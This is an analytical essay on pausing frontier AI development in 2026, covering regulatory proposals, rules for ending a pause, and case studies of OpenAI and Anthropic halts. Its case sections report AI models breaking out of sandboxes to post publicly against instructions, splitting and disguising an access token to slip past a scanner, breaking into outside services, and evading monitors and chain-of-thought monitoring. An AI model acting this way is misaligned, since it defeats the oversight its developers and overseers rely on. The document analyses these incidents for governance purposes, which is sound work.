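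Amodei's November proposal would give a regulator wider powers, covering training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the authorities could use a clearly defined procedure to block a model that posed risks society could not accept. They could also block a model that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security measures.

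In September, Amodei considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The thresholds also provide a condition for restarting, since a blocked company could resume once the agency decided that its safeguards were adequate for its model's capabilities.

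Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train". But a company that needs a licence can't begin training until the regulator approves, whereas under a blocking power it can begin unless the regulator objects. An understaffed agency would therefore stop almost all training under a licence system but almost none under a blocking power.

Anthropic has changed its position on this more than once during 2026:

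- In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government "block or deter the deployment" of a model if the danger of a catastrophe was serious enough. The wording covers deployment but not training.
- In the autumn, the company's draft bill limited government action to imminent risks of at least $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. Only federal judges could halt a model, and only the Commerce Department could ask them to, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays a report by Politico.
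- At the end of November, Amodei proposed an agency that could block training even without an imminent risk.

Courts are more independent of the company and the president than agencies are. But judges who need proof of imminent harm will usually have to wait until a dangerous model exists, which is too late for a pause on training. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), agrees with much of the November proposal but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation.

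The bigger doubt is whether a regulator would be competent to decide. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, so companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a good reason not to rely on a single approval, but a weaker reason to reject the regulator, since any other judge would have the same problem and a regulator can at least demand internal records.

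A regulator can also come under political pressure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating the bill in September. Officials with the power to block models could answer to a president who wants faster development, or to one who would be blamed for an accident but not for a delay. Published reasons and a right of appeal would make both kinds of pressure easier to see.

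### Experts, governments and the public

An expert council could bring more technical knowledge and be further from party politics. Finke describes two ways to use one. The parties could ask it for an overall forecast, such as the chance of human extinction from AI over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and lift the limits once they no longer reduced that chance by much. Or they could ask it only whether researchers had solved problems the parties chose in advance.

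An overall forecast comes closer to what governments want to know, but it includes judgements that are not technical. Experts may give different weights to mass unemployment and a small chance of a much worse disaster, and a government may accept more risk than they would. Asking experts narrower questions leaves those judgements to governments, but it doesn't settle whether solving the chosen problems is enough to end the pause.

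Scher and colleagues would let governments decide when a pause ends. Their proposed treaty has an Executive Council, initially only the US and China, that can change the training thresholds. They kept the number of parties needed to make changes small so that the council could act quickly. They expect the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

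Finke quotes three of their conditions for ending it:

- an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", where ASI means artificial superintelligence
- "strong misuse and proliferation controls"
- a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution"

The alignment condition depends on scientists agreeing. The controls are easier to inspect because the parties could examine how well they work on existing models. The global project requires governments to create an institution, and any state whose participation was essential could prolong the halt by refusing to join. Finke adds that states might be reluctant to create such a project because it could become powerful relative to them. Once created, the project would still need its own rules for deciding when to train a stronger model.

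On a two-member council, a rule that requires both governments to agree to a relaxation lets either one prolong the halt indefinitely, including for reasons unrelated to safety. If either can approve a relaxation alone, the less cautious government sets the limit for everyone.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, adds the public as a judge by requiring public buy-in as well as scientific consensus. The consensus would be a judgment about safety, which later evidence could prove wrong, and the buy-in would express what people are willing to accept. It makes sense to require both, because even a technically safe superintelligence would change people's lives in ways they might not want. OpenAI similarly calls the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence one "that society must answer", but doesn't say who would collect the answer.

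To apply the Statement, governments would have to turn "consensus" and "buy-in" into procedures. They might define consensus as 80 per cent agreement in a survey of researchers nominated by several countries, and buy-in as a vote in each country's legislature. But Finke thinks a survey of US and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers, and most countries lack reliable data on public opinion about AI limits. Requiring support in every country would also give each one a veto, while counting only the US and China would leave out most of the people affected.

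### What happens if nobody decides

The proposals also differ in what happens by default.

| Proposal | Who decides | What would allow work to restart | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Training starts in January |
| Amodei's waiting period | An agency, which can extend it | 60 to 90 days pass | The model becomes available for research |
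| Finke's treaty | The parties | Agreed conditions | The cap ends after five years |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress and the president | Comprehensive federal regulations | The pause continues |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | The Executive Council | Alignment consensus, misuse controls and a global project | The halt continues |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not named | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | The prohibition continues |

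If a pause expires by default, its supporters have to win each renewal, but if it lasts until someone lifts it, developers have to win the decision to restart. The same opinions can therefore lead to opposite results. If four of five parties want to continue a pause, it ends when renewal requires all five to agree but continues when lifting it requires all five. Under the second rule, it would continue even if four of the five wanted to lift it.

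The default also determines who has to produce evidence. If a pause lapses by default, its supporters have to show that the danger remains, even though developers hold most of the data about their models. If the pause lasts until lifted, developers have a reason to disclose that data. For a short pause with vague goals, a lapse is a reasonable protection against officials who never want to take responsibility for a restart. But when a pause is meant to prevent a catastrophe, it seems wrong to let the limits disappear because a meeting ended in deadlock.

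A pause with no fixed end date can still have a weak condition for lifting it, as the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar shows. Common Dreams reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Because the condition depends on whether regulations exist rather than whether models are safe, Congress could end the pause by passing weak regulations. A deadlocked Congress could also leave the pause in force for years after researchers had solved the safety problem.

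### An illustrative vote

Suppose three judges decide whether work may restart, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the work is safe or unsafe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three wrongly approve unsafe work is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The chance that all three approve safe work is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. For a majority, the chance of approving unsafe work is:

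3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

| Approvals needed | Chance that unsafe work restarts | Chance that safe work restarts |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 51.2% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| Any one | 48.8% | 99.2% |

Requiring a majority instead of unanimity raises the chance of a wrong restart by 9.6 percentage points and lowers the chance of a needless delay by 38.4 points. If the work is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, unanimity is better whenever a wrong restart would do more than four times as much harm as a needless delay. A catastrophe would do far more harm than that. A majority may be enough for a small step that the judges can mostly undo.

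Repeated applications change these figures. If judges see new evidence and make independent errors in each vote, a developer with three attempts under unanimity would win approval for safe work 88 per cent of the time and for unsafe work 2.4 per cent of the time. Judges taking a single majority vote would approve safe work only slightly more often, but unsafe work more than four times as often. With 12 attempts, the chance of approving unsafe work would rise to about 9 per cent under unanimity and 73 per cent under a majority, so the rule should limit how often a developer can reapply.

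The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Judges of a paused model would probably read the same test results, often from the developer. If the model recognised the tests and behaved well during them, the results would mislead all three judges.

Suppose the evidence misleads all three judges in one case out of ten. In the other nine, each judge errs independently 11 per cent of the time, so each is still right 80 per cent of the time overall.

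| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared error in one case out of ten | Completely shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity restarts unsafe work | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Unanimity restarts safe work | 51.2% | 63.2% | 80% |
| Majority restarts unsafe work | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| Majority restarts safe work | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |

If three judges share a small amount of error, they are more than twelve times as likely to agree unanimously on a wrong restart than if they shared none. If they share all their errors, three judges are no better than one, whatever the voting rule. Adding more judges who read the same report would help very little. Giving the judges different evidence would help more. For instance, one could test the model's behaviour, another could study its internal activity, and a third could examine records of its ordinary use.

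Judges may also have interests in the outcome. If one always approves, a majority vote needs only one more approval, and unsafe work restarts 36 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent under unanimity. If one always refuses, perhaps because its country gains from a rival's delay, no work can restart under unanimity, while a majority vote still permits 64 per cent of safe work. Unanimity therefore suits a panel that might include someone too close to the developers, but a majority vote is better if a member might be determined to block.

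### The gain-of-function funding pause

The US government's completed pause on funding some gain-of-function research shows how a pause can end. Such research gives a virus new or stronger properties, which can make it more dangerous to people. In October 2014, the White House announced that the government would release no new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread in mammals through the air.

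The scope was narrow. Researchers could go on studying naturally occurring viruses unless their tests were likely to strengthen them, and an agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The government only asked scientists with existing or private funding to stop voluntarily, so they could legally continue.

The announcement set no end date. The pause would last until a review had led the government to adopt a new policy on this research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of scientists, made recommendations in 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017 on how agencies should review such projects. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework on 19 December 2017, and the National Institutes of Health, part of that department, lifted the pause the same day, a little over three years after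 it began.

The ending condition was easy to verify, because anyone could see whether the government had adopted a policy. It was less accurate in Finke's sense, since nobody had to show that the paused experiments had become safe. Instead, a panel in the department would review individual projects before they were funded. The funding agency chose which projects to send to the panel, so the scope of review depended largely on how the agency read the definition.

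In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the framework gave no standard for deciding when a project was "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The advisory board concluded the same year that the definition was too narrow and could miss research that deserved review. An AI pause that ended when a regulator adopted a testing policy could have the same weakness, because development would resume once the policy existed, while the protection it gave would depend on how officials later applied it.

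## What developers stopped in 2026, and what restarted it

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their frontier work during 2026. Each company decided for itself what to halt and when to restart, and no rival agreed to stop the same work, so none of these stops was a coordinated pause. The table leaves out stops that the US government requested, which worked differently.

| Developer and date | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting | Who judged it | What happened |
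|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | Internal use of one long-running model | Work on its tests and safeguards | No pass mark published | OpenAI | Limited, monitored use returned |
| OpenAI, July–August | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet; two weeks of RL on models meant for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Stronger isolation and monitoring | OpenAI | RL resumed after two weeks; other jobs returned one at a time |
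| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | The run restarted |
| OpenAI, 20 September–1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Security testing | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | RL and internal use resumed after 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plans to train later models from the same base | None reported | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
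| Anthropic, July–August | External cyber evaluations; riskier RL environments | Other training | Unclear | Anthropic | RL work resumed after several weeks |
| Anthropic, November–January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale pretraining research | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Anthropic | Still in force in early December |
| Anthropic, autumn | Full internal deployment of one model; general release of new frontier models | More limited internal use | Unclear | Anthropic | No restart reported by 1 December |

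### A model suspended from internal use

Some time before July, OpenAI began limited internal use of a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry, but it also misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models stopped when a sandbox blocked them, while this one often kept looking for a way around the restriction.

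One task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, the public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, then posted to GitHub. On another task, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when its code ran. A monitor that checks one action at a time could easily miss this because each step can look harmless.

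OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier incidents with these safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

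This restart is unusually informative because OpenAI tested its repairs against the failures that had caused the stop. But OpenAI reported catching "considerably more" rather than giving a detection rate, and it notes that a model may not attempt the same thing again in a replay. The severity grades are also debatable, since one of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if the command had not timed out.

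Suspending the model couldn't undo its GitHub post either. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and a series of later record attempts cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also used the submitted method when another company tested that model on the contest. A pause on AI-assisted research would have the same problem, because rivals can keep using a leaked training method after the model that found it is offline.

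### OpenAI's July and August holds

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services, which the company did not name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately paused research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume, as OpenAI explained on 18 August. It also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment", and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

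Because of the phrase "intended for deployment", the two-week stop, read literally, would not have applied to the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack, which was for research only. The hold on code and internet access would have covered the prototype, because that hold depended on what a job could do, not on the company's plans for the model.

In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into them first. This order lets safety research start sooner but still holds it to the security rules. A team that labelled ordinary research as safety work would only get an earlier start, whereas an exemption could let it run that research in a weaker environment.

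Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This distinction matters when drafting a pause trigger, because a rule based on incidents takes effect only after a break-in, while one based on capability could have taken effect on 7 August, when OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

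OpenAI said on 18 August that it would establish "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead with the largest run. It restarted the run ten days later, after new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A secure environment limits the damage a model can do, but it is not evidence that the model is aligned. OpenAI may also have gathered evidence of alignment in those ten days, but outsiders could not tell whether it had met its own condition because it had not specified how much evidence would be enough.

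OpenAI kept some smaller experimental runs on hold after restarting the largest one. A compute cap would have let the smaller runs restart first. OpenAI's order makes sense if the main danger comes from where a run takes place and which tools the model has, since a small run in an insecure sandbox can do more harm than a large run in a secure one.

### The eleven-day stop in September

OpenAI's broadest stop of the year came after a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error in September. The company said it had paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

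OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference with its frontier models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The statement did not mention pretraining, which does not require a model to use tools, so pretraining may have continued throughout the pause.

OpenAI set out its evidence on 23 October, about three weeks after the restart, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had created offline environments for training and evaluation, then used its strongest models to attack them. If it ran those tests before 1 October, as its account implies, the stop on tool use must have exempted security testing.

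The attacking agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's services. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody knew at the time the problem was a security risk, and no new version came out then. A company that had installed every official update would still have been exposed.

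After the repairs, OpenAI concluded only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The case for restarting therefore depended heavily on monitoring, even though OpenAI's own research suggests that more capable models will be harder to monitor.

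A list of repaired flaws also says little about how many remain. Two independent teams of testers could give a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if it also found about half of all flaws, there are about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 flaws, so about five remain. If they had found only three flaws in common, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 still to find. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but in practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. Even so, a restart condition based on the overlap would be more demanding than one that only asked the company to fix the flaws it had found.

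Outside evaluators supplied some evidence, mostly about weaknesses. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

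### What stopping Astra meant

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while its September pause was still in effect. It planned to reuse the base model, which suggests that it blamed the model's misbehaviour on training done after pretraining.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, it is the first model OpenAI has released externally to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It also evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, although OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to it. If GPT-6.2 was built on the shelved model's base, OpenAI lost one release and perhaps a month or two, but kept the base model, which was the expensive part.

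Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt dangerous systems, separates several matters that the word "stop" combines:

- what people can technically interrupt
- who has the authority to interrupt it
- what evidence justifies doing so
- whose knowledge counts in the decision

Perez also warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

OpenAI stopped some of Astra's RL training, restricted its use of tools inside the company and cancelled a version's release, at different times and for different reasons. A statement that OpenAI "paused Astra" could refer to any of these actions. In each case, OpenAI had the authority to stop and restart, and it held most of the relevant information.

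### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier RL environments for several weeks in the summer, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Fortune (2026) described the RL measure more broadly, as a pause in "training of unreleased models". The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

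Since the harm had occurred during testing, it made sense to stop the tests. But if internal development continues while outside evaluations are stopped, people outside the company know less about each new version. A coordinated pause could avoid this by moving the tests to a safer site or by holding back development until testing resumes.

Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the pretraining delay that began in November, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The Straits Times reports that during the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure reflects a great deal of work, but it doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

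A commenter on the post by StanislavKrym asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on post-training anyway. The question is fair because Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Another commenter expected an employee to expose a fake pause. That would discourage an outright lie, but a company can sincerely announce a delay that barely affects its work. An auditor could find out by comparing Anthropic's November compute use with the schedule it had before deciding on the delay.

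Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. It requires a 14-day wait before a new model may help build others. These measures affect pretraining, internal use and release, but they don't stop post-training of models that have already finished pretraining, so Anthropic's strongest models could improve considerably before January.

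Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say what evidence would change that belief.

### Stops requested by the US government

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June ended after 19 days. The Commerce Department issued its directive on 12 June, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the known jailbreak, and the company restored worldwide access on 1 July. Access returned in stages. Perez calls this "a structured reopening" and says existing rules almost entirely omit such processes.

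This restart followed a specific repair and was judged by an outside party, conditions that the companies' own pauses mostly lacked. But the government never published the directive or disclosed a specific national-security finding, so the public couldn't tell whether the repair addressed the real concern. Anthropic wanted such decisions to follow a transparent process set out in law.

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest that same month at the government's request, and released it in July. The government had no legal power to require the delay and relied on voluntary agreements. Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments in the US, Europe and Asia suggests this is common. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains when operation may resume.

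In early December, the National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and keep any further work within a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026) relays this from a New York Times report. Of these cases, this comes closest to a shared stop because the same request went to two competitors. However, the request covers only one subject and does not show that either company complied.

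### What makes a scope workable

These cases show that a developer can halt a defined kind of work quickly and restart it in pieces. The clearest limits used observable features, such as whether a job can run code or reach the internet, which an inspector could check against network settings and job records. But an inspector would have to ask the company how it classifies its own work before applying a limit on "riskier" environments or models "intended for deployment".

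The ability to stop also has to exist before anyone needs it. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. For agentic systems, which can act on their own, the missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop them. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact proportions should be treated with some caution. The finding fits OpenAI's experience, though, as it had to build a monitor that could interrupt a long session before it returned its long-running model to use.

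Every completed stop was short, and developers could use the time to repair sandboxes, move jobs and expand monitoring while planning to resume much the same work. A pause lasting years would require them to find other uses for their staff and chips, and nothing in 2026 tested whether they could. The cases are also weak evidence about stopping all capabilities work, because other training or research continued each time.

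### Why restraint among rivals remains untested

A company that stops training because its own agents are escaping protects itself as well as everyone else, since continuing could expose it to lawsuits, loss of control over valuable systems or another attack. A coordinated pause is harder, since it requires a company with no recent accident to stop because a competitor's model is dangerous. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has stopped for that reason.

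The two companies' summer pauses happened at about the same time, but each company was responding to its own incidents, so the timing is not evidence that one was willing to follow the other. Not every developer slowed down. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Meta's acceleration doesn't show that it would reject a joint pause, because OpenAI's pause was not conditional on Meta's and did not oblige Meta to respond.

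Anthropic's pretraining delay comes closest to restraint, because the company had no incident of its own to fix. But its main competitor, OpenAI, had also lost time, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much. The published stops only partly support this, since OpenAI's two RL pauses total 25 days and Anthropic's delay is at least 42. The two companies' stops also affected different stages of training, so the days are not directly comparable.

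January will be a better test. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic's security work is unfinished, Anthropic will have to decide whether to extend the delay while it falls behind. An extension would be evidence that one company can hold back under pressure, though it wouldn't show that its rivals would do the same.

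## How scope and ending terms affect cost and credibility

None of OpenAI's and Anthropic's self-imposed pauses in 2026 appears to have taken an existing product off the market, so both companies lost time but kept their main source of income. A coordinated pause could cost far more or very little, depending on its scope.

### What four pauses would cost

Suppose every frontier developer observes a six-month pause but can go on selling the models it already sells.

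| What stops | Lost revenue | Lost benefits to users | Lost safety work | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of new models | Sales of finished models that stay inside the company | New abilities arrive up to six months late | Little inside companies, but outside researchers can't study the newest models | Public launches, but not private or classified use |
| Large training runs | Little at first; later, sales of the delayed models | Finished models can still come out, but their successors arrive late | Tests that need a stronger model | Activity in large data centres |
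| Large training runs and capabilities research | The same, plus sales from product improvements | Slower gains in price and quality as well | Work that reviewers can't separate from capabilities research | Staff, papers and records, though small experiments are easy to hide |
| Large training runs, capabilities research and internal use | The same, plus higher costs because staff lose AI help | Slower repairs and support as well | Research and monitoring that rely on frontier models, unless the rule exempts them | Job records and staff interviews, with some error |

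Developers keep earning revenue from existing models under all four. A pause that also withdrew those models, as Alaga and Schuett's scheme would on the broad reading, would cost much more. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to MarketBeat's automated stock report *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. Another MarketBeat report, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, cites an analyst's estimate that annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October and could approach $89.1 billion by December.

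At revenue of $81 billion a year, taking every model off sale for six months would cost Anthropic about $40 billion. If the models stayed on sale but revenue stopped growing, the loss would depend on how fast revenue would otherwise have grown. The analyst's figures imply growth of about 5 per cent a month if the increase takes two months, so six months of flat revenue would cost Anthropic about $8 billion. A pause on releases would probably cost less than that, because existing customers could still use more of the old models.

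A coordinated pause also protects each company from losing customers to a rival with a newer model. Anthropic had no such protection in 2022, when Amodei held back the first version of Claude for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the race Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway.

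A pause on large training runs could raise companies' revenue for a while, since they could use the idle chips to serve customers. The financial cost would come later, when the next generation of models was late.

A pause harms safety research most when it covers research and internal use. The AI Futures Project thinks most research mixes safety with capabilities, so a regulator would struggle to permit one and forbid the other. It suggests reserving a share of each company's compute for research whose results and code the company must publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. The share could start at 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25 per cent. However, companies might keep their best code out of these experiments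 to avoid leaking it, which would make the results less relevant to frontier models.

A ban on internal use also needs an exemption for monitoring, because OpenAI uses models to monitor other models. The ban would slow ordinary engineering too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Some of that code presumably fixes security problems.

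A pause on public releases is the easiest kind for outsiders to check, because customers notice a launch. But a company could still supply a new model for use on classified networks without the public knowing. Fudan University notes that in May 2026 the US Department of Defense agreed with eight technology firms, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on such networks.

A broader pause can be easier to check than a narrower one, because if all compute must serve outside customers, inspectors don't have to judge each internal project. They would still have to watch for a company that pays an outside firm to generate training data for it. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Every exemption for safety work or monitoring makes inspection harder again.

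### The jump when training resumes

During a pause on large training runs, chipmakers may keep delivering chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. If available compute grows by a factor of g each year and training efficiency by a factor of a, then after t years a developer could start a run that is effectively larger than the last one by:

(g × a)ᵗ

The examples below use g = 5 and a = 3. The value of g rounds up the Epoch AI figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, about 4.5-fold growth a year in the compute used to train top models. The value of a is Scher and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. Neither describes growth during a pause, and the total supply of chips may grow more slowly than the amount companies put into their largest runs.

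| Length of pause | Chips and methods both improve | Research stops but chip supply grows | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.9-fold | 2.2-fold | No jump |
| One year | 15-fold | 5-fold | No jump |
| Two years | 225-fold | 25-fold | No jump |

With g at 4.5, the six-month figure falls from 3.9 to 3.7. The "no jump" column applies if developers gain no usable chips and nobody finds a better method, even in secret. Meeting those conditions would require the cooperation of chipmakers, whose sales would suffer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express.

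Effective compute would have grown 3.9-fold over the same six months without a pause, so a 3.9-fold jump afterwards doesn't make AI more advanced than it would otherwise have been. The next model would also arrive later because its training starts later. However, the pause makes the step between models larger. Developers would probably have built and tested intermediate models during those six months, but after a pause they could make the whole jump in one training run and meet several new problems at once.

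Developers would end up above the no-pause path only if they progressed faster during the pause than they would have without it. Suppose the staff who normally manage large runs work on better methods instead, and the annual efficiency gain rises from threefold to fourfold. After six months, the possible run would be 4.5 times larger, about 15 per cent above the no-pause path. Stored training data could add to this gain, but researchers would be unable to test their ideas at full scale, which might slow progress by more than the other changes speed it up.

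A restart in stages would reduce this danger. If each new run could be at most 1.5 times larger than the last, developers would need four runs to cover a 3.9-fold gap. This would extend the delay, which would give companies eager to catch up a strong reason to object.

The AI Futures Project worries that the longer an international agreement lasted, the more "dry tinder" it would build up, such as large numbers of chips that nobody was using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, developers could start using them all for that at once. To deter this, the group's plan for an international slowdown includes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". It considers this less important for a US-only pause, which would be shorter.

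The least expensive pauses tend to be followed by the largest jumps in AI capabilities. Revenue from existing models pays for new chips, and continued research keeps staff productive, but both increase what a company can do on the day the pause ends. A larger jump would also bring users some of the delayed benefits sooner.

### When rivals can believe a promise

A company that expects its rivals to cheat has little reason to stop. In a simple model, a party complies if:

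G < p × F

A party complies with a pause when pF > G, where G is its gain from cheating, p is the chance that others detect the violation, and F is the penalty it would then suffer. If cheating is worth $10 billion and the penalty is $20 billion, the party complies when the chance of detection is 60 per cent, since the expected penalty is $12 billion, but cheats when the chance is 40 per cent and the expected penalty falls to $8 billion.

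The next table uses invented figures to show how scope affects the penalty needed. The last column is G divided by p, the amount the penalty has to exceed.

| Secret violation | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a new model | $8 billion | 95% | $8.4 billion |
| Running a large training run | $10 billion | 80% | $12.5 billion |
| Doing capabilities research | $6 billion | 20% | $30 billion |
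| Using a new model internally | $10 billion | 40% | $25 billion |

In this example, violators gain the least from doing banned research, but deterring them takes the largest penalty because small experiments are easy to hide. A pause that includes research may therefore be less credible than one that covers only large training runs, even though it would hold back capabilities more if everyone complied.

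Widening the scope can also raise the gain from cheating. A company that secretly continues research after all its rivals have stopped could get months ahead, an advantage it wouldn't have if everyone were allowed to do the same research. But a wider scope can make cheating easier to detect if it removes the need to sort permitted work from forbidden work, as in a rule that reserves all compute for customers.

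Penalties can only partly make up for poor detection. Fines are limited by what a company can pay, and a powerful state may refuse to pay at all. Detection also has to come early enough, because a developer that finishes a far stronger model before anyone notices may no longer fear the punishment.

The model leaves out some reasons to comply. A company gains less from cheating if it thinks continued training could harm it as well as others, and managers may keep a promise because they think they should. Managers also need to trust whoever imposes the penalty. The AI Futures Project points out that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that favouritism is easier to spot under a compute rule that applies equally to every frontier company.

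### How a company can leave early without breaking its promise

Vague ending terms lower the expected penalty for breaking a pause, even if inspectors see everything. Suppose a company would gain $4 billion by restarting early and owe $20 billion if others proved a breach. If the agreement allows a restart only after two outside teams have failed to break out of the company's sandbox, others could probably prove a breach. At a 90 per cent chance of proof, the expected penalty is $18 billion. If the agreement requires only "adequate security", the company can argue that it has met the condition. At a 10 per cent chance of proof, the expected penalty is $2 billion, which is less than the company would gain by restarting early.

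If the company alone judges its own security, the chance of proving that it broke the terms of the pause is close to zero. It could restart without cheating or meaning to mislead anyone, because people who want to continue tend to find the evidence for continuing more convincing.

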